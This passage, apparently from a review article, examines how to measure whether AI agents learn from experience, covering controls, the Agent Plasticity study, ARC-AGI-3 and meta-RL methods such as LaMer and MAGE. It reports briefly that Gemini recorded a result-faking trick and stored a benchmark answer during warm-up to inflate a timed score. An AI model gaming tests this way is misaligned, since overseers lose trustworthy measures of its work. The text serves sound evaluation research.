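They first checked whether good proposals exist. A model wrote 100 skills, or sets of instructions, based on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The researchers tried each skill 16 times on ten other tasks. Average success was 49.2%, and choosing the best skill for each task would have raised it to 61.8%. Most of this rise is the winner's curse again, because even if all 100 skills were identical, the best would appear better than average by chance. After allowing for that, about 3.4 percentage points remain.

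Zeng and colleagues also point to one skill that reached 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is less convincing, because luck could produce a lead of that size. With 160 attempts per skill, the standard error is up to 4 points, and the best of 100 equally good skills would be expected to score about 2.5 standard errors, or up to 10 points, above the average.

The next experiment tested whether the usual selection methods could find the better skills. A selector that chose between two skills using one attempt at each of 11 tasks picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full records of the attempts did no better. In a third experiment, the researchers retested every version from 16 runs of two methods. The systems had recorded average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points on their own validation tasks, but careful retesting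 on the same tasks put the change between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

This is strong evidence that common practice cannot identify small improvements, at least on Terminal-Bench, but weaker evidence that identifying them is the main bottleneck in general. Hu and Tang made improvements easier to identify by using 256 questions instead of 16. This raised the real gains on question classification by 6 to 10 points. It made no clear difference in school mathematics, where none of their methods gained much and the models may have had few good changes to find.

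A gain can be far too large to be noise and still show little about an agent's ability. Reported gains for some methods are 10 to 40 points, but Zeng and colleagues found that many of these came from shortcuts in the tests. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, adding one sentence to the original prompt, such as an instruction to use the only answer format the grading program accepted, typically reproduced 90% of the gain. After the researchers repaired the tests that had such shortcuts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

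### The controls a claim needs

An unchanged agent must take the same tests as the improved one, and take them several times. Four further controls rule out other explanations:

1. **The same number of attempts.** Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, let agents use five attempts per task to revise their scaffold, without access to the correct results. Average success on Terminal-Bench was 67.4%, compared with 68.2% for the original scaffold. Making five attempts with the original scaffold and letting the model pick the best one gave 72.3%. Some methods do pass this control. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, adapting the scaffold to each game scored 80% higher than refining attempts with a fixed one.
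2. **Irrelevant experience.** A claim that an agent learned from its past needs the comparison with unrelated or scrambled records described in the previous section. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) applies it to agents that play Minecraft. Related experience sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt, but with only five runs, every confidence interval included zero.
3. **Fresh tasks for the final score.** No task used to write or select a change should count towards the reported gain. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.
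4. **Several complete runs, with tasks in different orders.** Repeating only the final test shows how much one finished agent's score varies. It does not show whether the method would produce an equally good agent a second time.

Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the number of complete runs that each of two methods needs:

N ≥ 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

Δ is the true difference between the methods, τ is the standard deviation in quality between agents from different runs, and σ is the standard deviation between repeated tests of the same agent. The median lead in the surveyed papers was 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, the two sources of variation typically have a combined standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so N is 2 × (2.8 / 3.4)² × 4.1², or about 23 runs. Only six of the 171 published results in the survey averaged over more than one run.

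Showing that an agent is learning to learn takes even more data. A gain is the difference between two scores, and a change in the speed of learning is the difference between two gains, so it depends on four scores. If all four vary independently and by the same amount, the variance is twice that of a single gain. Detecting that an agent gains 5 points more on late tasks than on early ones therefore takes about twice as many runs as detecting a gain of 5 points.

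## Improvement that carries over to new tasks

An agent's real improvement on some tasks may not carry over to others. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 study how the model LongCat-2.0 handled three tasks in optimising computer systems. Over four rounds, Opus revised the standing instructions and automatic reminders in LongCat's scaffold. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new scaffold raised LongCat's average score by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, but it brought no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

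Papers often call all such gains self-improvement. A better score on the same task supports the claim that an agent learns from experience, as long as a copy without that experience does worse, but what the agent learned may be as narrow as the position of one mine. If it also does better on new tasks of the same kind, it has learned something more general, and more general still if the gain survives a change in conditions, such as a stronger opponent. These results are all evidence for the first two of the four claims distinguished earlier, that an agent adapts and that it learns from experience. They don't show where the agent's way of learning came from or whether that way is improving.

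### Agent Plasticity

The most detailed study of improvement on new tasks comes from Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*. They had agents with frozen weights practise board games for 20 rounds. An agent starts every game with an empty context, so it can carry over only the files it has written: Python programs, strategies and notes. After each round of training games, the same model reads the records, along with feedback on its moves, and revises the files:

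Iₜ₊₁ = U(Iₜ, Eₜ)

*I* is the collection of files, *E* is the evidence from the training games, and *U* is the revision procedure. Software rejects revisions that fail basic checks, such as whether the code runs, but it does not test whether the agent plays better with them.

In the harder of two chess settings, a round has 16 training games and 12 held-out games against the chess program Stockfish, weakened to various levels. Another 12 held-out games are against a stronger version of Stockfish than any in training. The revision step never uses the held-out games or their scores. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

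Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% in the held-out games before any practice and averaged 73.3% over the last five rounds. Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from near zero to 36.9%. Several other models stayed close to their starting scores, and a few got worse. The starting scores are rough because they come from only twelve games, with a standard error of up to 14 points. But the two Claude models' gains of 36 and 41 points are about 2.4 and 3 times the standard error of the difference, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Each model seems to have had only one run in each setting, and another complete run might give quite different gains.

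#### What the agents wrote

Much of the improvement in chess came from programming. In a game before any practice, GPT-5.6 Sol chose each move itself and soon lost a pawn and a knight. After the first round it wrote a chess program, and by round 18 its notes included an instruction to run the program immediately, without looking at anything else. The program chose every move in a held-out game and won. Sol very probably learned how to write chess programs during training, so practice may mainly have prompted it to use that ability.

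Other changes depended more clearly on experience. In one training game, Sol's program moved its queen early, which Stockfish rated as a mistake worth slightly more than a pawn. Sol added the move to a list of moves to avoid in that exact position. When the position came up in a held-out game two rounds later, the program moved a knight instead. When Singh and colleagues deleted the entry, later versions of the program chose the queen move again. The entry therefore caused the change, but it can help only when that exact position recurs.

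Fable 5 learned something broader. After one of its training games reached the limit of 300 moves, counting both sides, and scored zero, it changed its program to value a draw more highly as the limit approached. The limit is a rule of this test, not of chess, so the change probably came from that game rather than from the model's general knowledge.

#### Points per thousand dollars

Agent plasticity, the measure that gives the paper its name, is the gain in held-out score for each $1,000 spent on learning:

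plasticity = (later score − first score) / cost of learning

The cost covers the training games and all revisions of the files, including rejected ones. An agent that gains 30 points for its first $200 and nothing for the next $200 has a plasticity of 150 points per $1,000 at the halfway mark and 75 at the end. To make the result depend less on when the experiment stops, Singh and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the scores and stop counting at the first round where the curve has completed 90% of its rise.

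They combined the results for chess, Go on a 5×5 board, and Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board:

| Model | Points gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 (no reliable rise) |

GPT-5.5 has no figure because it was still improving slowly when the runs ended. Fable 5 reached the highest scores but cost much more per point than Sol or Opus 5. The ranking also depends on what companies charge, so halving a model's price would double its plasticity without changing how it learns.

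#### Stronger opponents and NetHack

Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. In Go, Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% against opponents of the usual strength and from 0% to 50% against a stronger one. In Hex, however, Sol improved more against the stronger opponent, rising from 28.1% to 78.1%, than against the usual ones, where it rose from 40% to 77.5%.

Lessons may transfer just as well to a new task even if they raise the score there by fewer percentage points. Under Elo, the usual chess rating system, a player who gains 200 rating points raises their expected score from 24% to 50% against an opponent who was rated 200 points higher, but only from 3% to 9% against one who was rated 600 points higher.

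Singh and colleagues also tested six models on NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, for 40 rounds of practice. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 in the earliest games to about 5,800 in the last five rounds. No other model improved reliably. The score of Sol, the most efficient learner on the board games, fell from about 570 to 420. The games changed every round, but all six models played the same games in each round, so easier games would not explain why only Opus 5.5 made a large gain. But its scores varied a great deal, and in one round three of the ten games accounted for 69% of its points.

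One lesson concerned prayer, which heals a NetHack character only if the character is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed too recently. Opus 5.5 had written a program that refused risky prayers, but in an early game it bypassed the program, prayed and died. It then wrote a rule to pray only through the program. Nine rounds later, it waited until the program allowed a prayer and was fully healed. Agents in later rounds still sometimes broke the rule and died.

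#### Missing, unused and inadequate files

An agent can fail to improve because it never wrote the file it needed, ignored the file, or made a mistake despite using it. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the mistakes into these groups, using logs to check whether the agent had opened or run each file.

In chess, weak learners mostly ignored their files. When they had a relevant file, GPT-5.6 Luna used none in about 98% of decisions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 87%, compared with 2% to 6% for Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol. These four also made fewer mistakes, about 0.16 per decision compared with 0.38 for the other models. In Go and Hex, some mistakes came from missing files, some from unused files and some from inadequate ones.

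The four models were using a relevant file when they made between 83% and 99% of their remaining chess mistakes. This does not by itself show that the files were bad, because an agent that uses a file in nearly every decision will also make nearly all its mistakes while using one. But frequent use does not guarantee good play. In Go, the share of decisions in which Opus 4.8 used its files successfully rose from about 60% to 93%, while its held-out score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%.

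Some files were inadequate. Luna had lost games by running out of model calls, so its notes included an instruction to play the first legal move listed without comparing alternatives. In one game this gave away a knight and later allowed checkmate. GPT-5.5 kept adding rules against a particular knight capture, but its program checked a list of prepared openings before the rules, and that list contained the capture.

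#### Experience or extra computation

The design does not separate the effect of experience from the effect of extra computation. Between rounds, a model gets time to write, test and repair its programs, and it might write an equally good chess program without having played. Singh and colleagues suggest, but did not run, a comparison with a control agent that gets the same budget for revising its files but no records of games. Their results are strong evidence that some frozen models can improve their play on new games of the same kind, but weaker evidence about how much of the improvement comes from past games.

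### With and without earlier experience

Deleting an agent's experience is a more direct test. Li and colleagues did this in the middle of long tasks in AI research and development, such as speeding up a program. One copy of the agent continued normally, while another received the same half-finished solution but lost its context, its notes and the comments in the code. The researchers compared the next version each copy saved. Experience raised the average score for six of seven models, by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gain may come from familiarity with the code, since the second copy had to work out what the existing solution did before improving it.

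In a test of transfer between tasks, each model wrote a page of lessons from its best attempt at one task and read them before attempting others of the same kind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093, GPT-5.5's by 0.063 and GLM-5.2's by 0.040. Claude Opus 4.7's hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking the constraints and restoring the last good version, and the number of its attempts that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none.

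The selection of tasks may have inflated these gains. Li and colleagues chose 19 tasks on which every model's earlier attempts had left room for improvement, then used those same attempts as the scores without lessons. Scores that are low by chance tend to rise on new attempts, even if the lessons are useless. However, GLM-5.2 lost its gains when it read LongCat's lessons instead of its own, which suggests that the content of the lessons mattered.

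Agents can also carry bad lessons over to new tasks. After one task, Gemini recorded a way of faking results as a useful technique. In a later task, which timed how fast a program computed a kind of digital fingerprint, Gemini stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62, although the computation was no faster.

#### Personal assistants

Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, tested agents that serve one user over many sessions. The benchmark has 26 scenarios with 204 episodes, and the software clears the agent's context between episodes. Each test episode runs once with access to what the agent saved earlier and once without, using the same prompt and tools. Access raised the overall score of all seven models, by between 0.13 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the models, the gains differ greatly by type of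 task:

| What the task requires | Average gain from saved information |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact or preference | 0.30 |
| Replacing an outdated fact or rule | 0.26 |
| Repeating a technical procedure | 0.10 |
| Consulting a stored reference at the right moment | 0.08 |

The two largest gains come partly from how the tasks are designed, because an agent cannot guess a preference that the user mentioned only in an earlier session. Remembering the preference is useful and counts as learning from experience, but it's closer to keeping a record than to acquiring a skill. The result for procedures is better evidence of acquiring a skill. In the last group, the researchers stored the reference themselves, so the gain doesn't come from the agent's experience.

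The effect of saved information also depends on the scaffold. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, saved information raised the score by 0.13 in the Hermes scaffold but lowered it by 0.08 in Agent-Zero. Xue and colleagues leave for future work whether agents can improve how they decide what to store, retrieve and update.

#### Related and unrelated practice in Minecraft

*MC-EvoBench* controls for the content of the experience as well as its presence. An agent practises in Minecraft, and the researchers then reset the world and empty its inventory, so only its stored experience carries over. Some agents practise tasks related to the test, some practise unrelated tasks, and some practise the related tasks in a shuffled order. Others have no practice. The table shows the average share of the test's stages that agents completed over five runs, in per cent:

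| Practice | Crafting with another kind of wood | Making a wooden tool | Making a stone tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 32 | 15 |
| Related | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Unrelated | 20 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Related, shuffled | 50 | 24 | 7.5 |

Related practice never beat having no practice on this measure. Its advantage over the average of the two other kinds of practice was 5 points for the wood task and zero for both tools. Every confidence interval included zero, and the one for the wood task ran from −72 to +82 points, which is too wide to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm. The 5-point advantage depended on a single run, and without that run the difference would have been −19 points.

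The agents also had little useful experience to carry over. Even in related practice, they completed only 8% to 15% of the stages. Most runs on the benchmark's longer tasks stopped before the agent crafted a stick. The study therefore provides no evidence of transfer, but it also provides little evidence about agents that can play Minecraft well enough to learn from their successes.

### Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI-3

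In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified form:

efficiency = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

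If two systems reach the same skill, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less practice scores higher. The difficulty term gives more credit when the test differs more from what the system has already encountered. The full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly, so it can guide test design but can't be applied directly. Agent plasticity also divides a gain by the resources used to achieve it, but it ignores prior knowledge, so a model with prior knowledge of how to write a chess program gets full credit for improving with few resources.

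ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in a series that Chollet began, consists of small games without instructions. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent receives a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to find out what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need on their first try. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline, the median among players who finished the level.

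Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring. In late July, Claude Opus 5 held the record with 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The newer results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which covers results released on 4 December. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. A provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between actions and summarises long histories.

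| Model | Standard setup, % | Provider adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The gap between the two setups suggests that much of what had looked like slow learning was forgetting. Similarly, OpenAI's earlier *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the threefold rise in GPT-5.6's scores to retaining the model's reasoning and summarising its context.

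Doing well at these games is good evidence that an agent learns from experience, because it has to discover the rules by acting. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent whose method is easy to inspect. It tries short series of actions to test a guess about the rules, then records in files which rules it has confirmed, which guesses it has ruled out and which scripts it can reuse. Its weights are not trained on the test games. Its best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

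The results also give some support to the claim that agents carry a learned adaptation rule. GPT-5.5 scored below 1% and newer models score above 60% without an adapter, most likely because of differences in training. But some of that training may have covered similar games, which Chollet's formula would count as prior knowledge. The benchmark cannot show whether an agent is still improving how it learns, because the score does not compare how quickly the agent learns later games with how quickly it learned the first.

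### When a faster learner would show

Like the invented agent A, an agent can improve on every task without getting better at learning. Suppose it closes a fixed share *a* of the gap between its score and 100 in every round of practice:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + a × (100 − Sₜ)

If the agent starts at 20 and *a* is 0.1, its score rises to 28, then to 35.2, and passes 90 after 20 rounds. In a new game of the same difficulty, it starts at 20 again and follows the same curve. The agent is learning to learn only if *a* itself grows from game to game. If *a* had grown to 0.2 by the thirtieth game, the agent would reach 36 after one round and pass 90 after ten.

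The curves in *Agent Plasticity* show the first kind of change. The revision procedure *U* uses the same model throughout, but its input includes the agent's files, so good notes on how to study a game could in principle improve later revisions. A single curve for one game can't show whether such notes help, because progress also slows as the score nears its maximum and the easy improvements run out. Singh and colleagues also note that their separate runs don't establish whether strategies for improvement transfer between tasks.

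An experiment could test this by extending their method to many games:

1. Researchers invent 40 games with different hidden rules and set ten of them aside.
2. An agent with frozen weights practises the other 30 in random order, for the same number of rounds each. It has one folder for the current game, which the software empties when the game ends, and another for advice on how to learn any game, such as "change one thing at a time". It keeps the second folder and may rewrite it.
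3. The researchers save a copy of the advice folder at the start and after 10, 20 and 30 games.
4. They give each copy to a fresh agent, which practises the ten reserved games with the same budget and takes a held-out test before and after.

Suppose agents with the empty starting folder improve from 20% to 40% on the reserved games, while agents with the final folder improve from 20% to 60%. The advice in the final folder would have doubled the gain from the same amount of practice. Easier games could not explain the difference, because all the agents play the same ones. If agents with the final folder instead started at 40% and ended at 60%, they would have gained the same 20 points as agents with the empty folder. The final folder would have given them useful knowledge without making them learn faster.

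Two more folders would rule out other explanations. One would contain meaningless text of the same length, and the other, advice that the same model wrote with an equal computing budget but without playing any games. If that advice worked just as well, the agent would have benefited from extra thought, not from experience. If the advice from 30 games worked better than both of these and the advice from ten games, the agent would have improved its own adaptation rule while in use, which is the fourth and strongest claim.

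If an agent's gain on one game has a standard deviation of 20 points, the earlier formula for comparing two methods gives about 63 games per folder to detect a 10-point difference, or six or seven plays of each of the ten reserved games. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 250 games per folder. The researchers would also have to repeat the whole series with several agents and different orders of games.

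## Training agents to learn across attempts

The agents in *Agent Plasticity* kept the same weights throughout, so any skill they had at learning from practice came from earlier training. Developers can also train that skill directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task is rewarded separately, and a failed attempt receives nothing even if it reveals how to succeed next time. Meta-reinforcement learning rewards a whole series of attempts at the same task, as RL² did with its mazes. Jiang and colleagues applied this idea to language agents in a method called LaMer.

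### How a failure earns credit

In LaMer's training, the agent gets up to three attempts at each task, and the series ends as soon as it succeeds. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the returns of the three attempts. The training tries to make the average of this sum as large as possible:

g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃

Here, δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later attempts count for less, as γ does for later actions within an attempt. An action in the second attempt cannot change the result of the first, so only the part δg₂ + δ²g₃ depends on it. Dividing by δ, so that each attempt counts its own return in full, gives the credit for the second attempt. The same reasoning gives all three:

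first attempt: g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃

second attempt: g₂ + δg₃

third attempt: g₃

Suppose the agent fails twice and then succeeds, and a success counts as 1. With a δ of 0.6, the default in LaMer, the first failure gets a credit of 0.36 and the second gets 0.6. With a δ of 0.9, the credits are 0.81 and 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give both failures zero. In the earlier Minesweeper example, where the agent lost once and then won with a return of about 8.1, the losing attempt would get 0.6 × 8.1, or about 4.9.

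The careless click on a mine would also get some of that credit. But training compares each series of attempts with others on the same board, and a win on the first attempt would have earned the full 8.1, so the agent still has an incentive to avoid the mine.

A made-up choice between two strategies shows when exploring pays. An agent has two attempts. If it plays safe, it wins 40% of the time on each attempt and learns nothing from a failure. If it explores, it wins only 20% of first attempts, but 80% of second attempts after a failure. The expected totals are:

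playing safe: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × δ = 0.4 + 0.24δ

exploring: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × δ = 0.2 + 0.64δ

Exploring is better than playing safe if δ is above 0.5. With a δ of zero, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning, playing safe is twice as good as exploring. In the experiments, a δ of 0.6 worked best for the box-pushing game Sokoban and the simulated shop WebShop, while Minesweeper benefited from a δ of 0.9.

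LaMer also trains the agent to write Reflexion-style notes after its failures, whereas Reflexion doesn't train the model. LaMer treats writing the note as another action and trains it on the reward from the next attempt, so the kinds of notes that tend to precede success become more likely. In terms of the two loops, ω is the model's weights, which training changes over many tasks, and θ is the notes and records in the context, which change from one attempt to the next.

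### LaMer's results

Jiang and colleagues gave both kinds of training 24 attempts at each task. LaMer grouped them into eight series of three, while ordinary reinforcement learning kept them separate. LaMer still took about twice as long, because the attempts in a series have to run one after another. Both started from the small model Qwen3-4B. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary methods, by the percentage of tasks each agent had solved within one, two and three attempts.

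| Task and training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper, ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| WebShop, ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper, LaMer's agent did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt, but two further attempts added 30.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary agent. With Llama-3.1-8B, further attempts also added more with LaMer (17.9 points) than without it (3.1).

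In these tests, the ordinary agent could not see its earlier attempts, so it could not learn from them. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same records and notes as LaMer's agent, its success within three attempts rose from 55.1% to 60.4% on Minesweeper and from 44.1% to 47.9% on Sokoban, and fell slightly on WebShop. This reduced LaMer's lead on Minesweeper from 19.3 points to 14.0. The remaining lead comes from the training, but not necessarily from the credit for later attempts, because LaMer's agent had also practised with notes and records in its context and the ordinary agent had not.

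A second problem with the table is that it counts a board as solved if any attempt succeeds, so an agent can gain simply by trying different things. Ordinary training makes an agent's attempts more alike, and repeating nearly the same clicks rarely helps. LaMer preserves more variety. If its agent had a 44.1% chance of solving any given board on each attempt, three independent attempts would solve about 83% of boards without any learning. The true figure would be lower because some boards are harder than others, but the rise to 74.4% alone isn't enough to conclude that the agent used what it found out. The obvious control is a copy of the trained agent that loses its memory after each attempt, but none of the published comparisons includes one.

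An experiment with different kinds of memory gives indirect evidence. The researchers trained separate agents that kept only the records of their attempts, only their notes, or both. The table shows success within three attempts, in per cent:

| Memory | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Notes only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

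Notes alone worked best in every case. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse in agents without such training, which relied on records and mostly ignored summarised lessons. Training may explain the difference, since it favours notes that are useful in the next attempt. But writing a note also gives the model extra time to think about the task, and separating the two effects would require a comparison with filler text. Some notes are also unsound, such as the confused Minesweeper advice quoted earlier.

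To test whether the skill carries over to other tasks, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld (placing, examining, cleaning and heating objects) and tested them on two new kinds. LaMer's agent succeeded at 81.0% of the cooling tasks, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary agent, and at 50.2% of the tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. Some of this lead may again come from memory, because the fairer comparison did not include ALFWorld. The new tasks are also similar to the old ones. For example, cooling an object differs from heating it mainly in using the fridge instead of the microwave.

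### Rewarding every success or only the last

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, ORBIT, on games that differ more from those in training. The agent trained on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and was tested on a maze and Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The agent plays each task three times with the full record of earlier episodes in its context. Its reward is the number of episodes it wins, with no discount between episodes, and it is not prompted to reflect.

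The paper reports success in each episode separately. Extra tries cannot raise the success rate of the third episode, so this is a better measure of learning than the one used for LaMer. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B on 256 versions of each game:

| Training | Maze, third episode | Mastermind, third episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary, on the same five games | 45% | 21% |
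| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

Mastermind's resemblance to Wordle, one of the training games, can't fully explain ORBIT's success at it, because the ordinary agent had also practised Wordle and did worse at Mastermind than the untrained model. In the maze, which is less like the training games, ORBIT led the ordinary agent by only 10 points. That is a little more than twice the standard error, so the difference between these two trained models is probably real, but another training run might give a different gap.

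In the maze, too, most of the increase in exploration came from ordinary training. After failing once, ORBIT's agent reached an average of 4.69 new positions in the next episode, compared with 4.11 for the ordinary agent and 1.64 for the untrained model. In one printed example, ORBIT's agent recalls that going up from a certain spot had failed before, so it goes right instead and reaches the goal. Nobody had told it to review its earlier episodes at that moment.

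Lin and colleagues found larger gains in larger models, and their 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But to compare sizes, they used the saved version of each model that succeeded most often in the third episode, which favours versions that scored well by chance. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they come from the model after 100 training steps.

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) rewards an agent for improving from one attempt to the next. For three attempts with scores R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards are R₁, R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂. Ignoring discounting, these add up to R₃, so only the last attempt's score affects the total. A success scores 10 and a failure −10. An agent that fails twice and then succeeds gets rewards of −10, 0 and 20, which add up to 10. An agent that succeeds three times gets 10, 0 and 0, the same total. This leaves the agent free to experiment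 in early attempts, but it would be a poor way to train an assistant whose first mistake costs somebody money.

To test this reward, the researchers trained other agents on the same kind of series but gave each attempt only its own score. These agents had lower final success, even though they also trained with earlier attempts in their context. The reward therefore added something beyond practice with a memory, which bears on the question that LaMer's experiments left open.

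The same paper weakens the case for LaMer, which scored below ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%), WebShop (70.3% against 79.7%) and a three-card form of poker (59.4% against 65.6%). It did slightly better in ALFWorld and much better at noughts and crosses. Jiang and colleagues had found LaMer well ahead on Sokoban and WebShop. Both groups used Qwen3-4B, but Yang and colleagues let it reason at length before acting, which may have changed the result. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. LaMer's advantage may therefore depend on details of the set-up. The same could be true of MAGE, which came first or joint first in all five environments in its developers' tests.

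MAGE also trains against varied opponents without telling the agent which one it faces. In noughts and crosses, these included random players, players with fixed habits and a search program. Against a stronger search program than any in training, the agent's share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% over the series. This is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems, because sound defence always secures a draw, so the agent could have reached 100% without learning anything about this opponent.

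### A learning rule written in words

In all these methods, the learned way of learning is hidden in the weights. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, learn it as a text that anyone can read. Gemini 3 Flash, with frozen weights, plays a text adventure for six episodes. After each episode, GPT-5 reads the records and rewrites the player's instructions. A separate text, the meta-prompt, tells GPT-5 how to do this. The meta-prompt is the adaptation rule, and it is all that the outer loop changes:

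1. Play six episodes of a training game with the current meta-prompt.
2. Have a model set aside the facts about that particular game, look for problems in how GPT-5 revised the instructions, and write a new meta-prompt.
3. Play six episodes of each validation game with both versions.
4. Keep the new version if it does better on average, after adjusting for how much the scores on each game usually vary.

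This takes 12 to 15 rounds and costs about $30 to $70 for each benchmark. The score for a session gives more weight to later episodes:

W = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + 6 × S₆) / (21 × highest possible score)

S₁ to S₆ are the scores of the six episodes, and 21 is the sum of the weights. With three episodes and a highest possible score of 100, scores of 10, 20 and 30 would give 140/600, or 0.23, while the same scores in reverse would give 0.17. But three scores of 30 would give 0.30, so a high W does not by itself show improvement. Comparing two versions of the design that differ only in their meta-prompt is still informative, because the meta-prompt has no effect until the first episode is over. Both versions start with the same player, so apart from luck, any difference in W must come from how well the player improves afterwards.

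The table shows W, averaged over five runs, for three games not used in training. EvoTest, the strongest rival method on these games, revises the agent's whole configuration between episodes.

| Method | Balances | Library | Zork 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.142 | 0.184 | 0.356 | 0.228 |
| Same design, untrained rule | 0.200 | 0.409 | 0.248 | 0.286 |
| EvoTest | 0.197 | 0.355 | 0.423 | 0.325 |
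| Learned rule | 0.292 | 0.522 | 0.427 | 0.414 |

The learned rule beat the untrained one in every game, but three games are too few to show how widely the rule works, and Zork 3 belongs to the same series as Zork 1, a training game. On Zork 3, the untrained rule did worse than no learning, and the learned rule barely beat EvoTest. With meta-prompts trained for other benchmarks, the learned rule scored 0.766 on two unseen kinds of website, compared with 0.722 for the untrained rule. After training on customer service for airlines and shops, it scored 0.583 on customer service for a telecoms company, compared with 0.433 for the untrained rule.

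One session of Balances, with scores of 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25, illustrates the rule. After the second episode, the player was stuck at a pair of scales. GPT-5 suggested adding a silver coin to one side. When that failed, it suggested casting a spell on the scales, which also failed. Since the player had followed the instructions exactly, GPT-5 concluded that the idea was wrong and dropped it instead of rewording it. It then worked out from the records that the silver coin should replace a bronze one, which solved the puzzle. The wrong guesses did not lower the score, because each new set of instructions began with the commands that had already earned points.

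The meta-prompt contains instructions for this behaviour. GPT-5 should check whether the player followed the previous advice, and should place uncertain experiments where a failure would do little harm. These are rules about how to learn, but the meta-prompt also includes guidance on how to interpret a text adventure's reply that an object can't be seen. This knowledge of a type of game may account for some of the gain. Lou and colleagues trained a separate meta-prompt for each benchmark, so a natural test would be to use the text-adventure meta-prompt on website tasks.

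An outer loop can also learn things that help only on its training tasks, which is the meta-overfitting that Hospedales and colleagues warned of. When the researchers used the prompt optimiser GEPA as the outer loop, with a small model in place of GPT-5, its meta-prompt filled with solutions to a training game, such as which street leads to instant death and the exact words for shooting a man. On unseen games, GEPA scored 0.198, compared with 0.232 for Meta-TTL's own outer loop and 0.168 with no training.

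### Lessons that must help with new tasks

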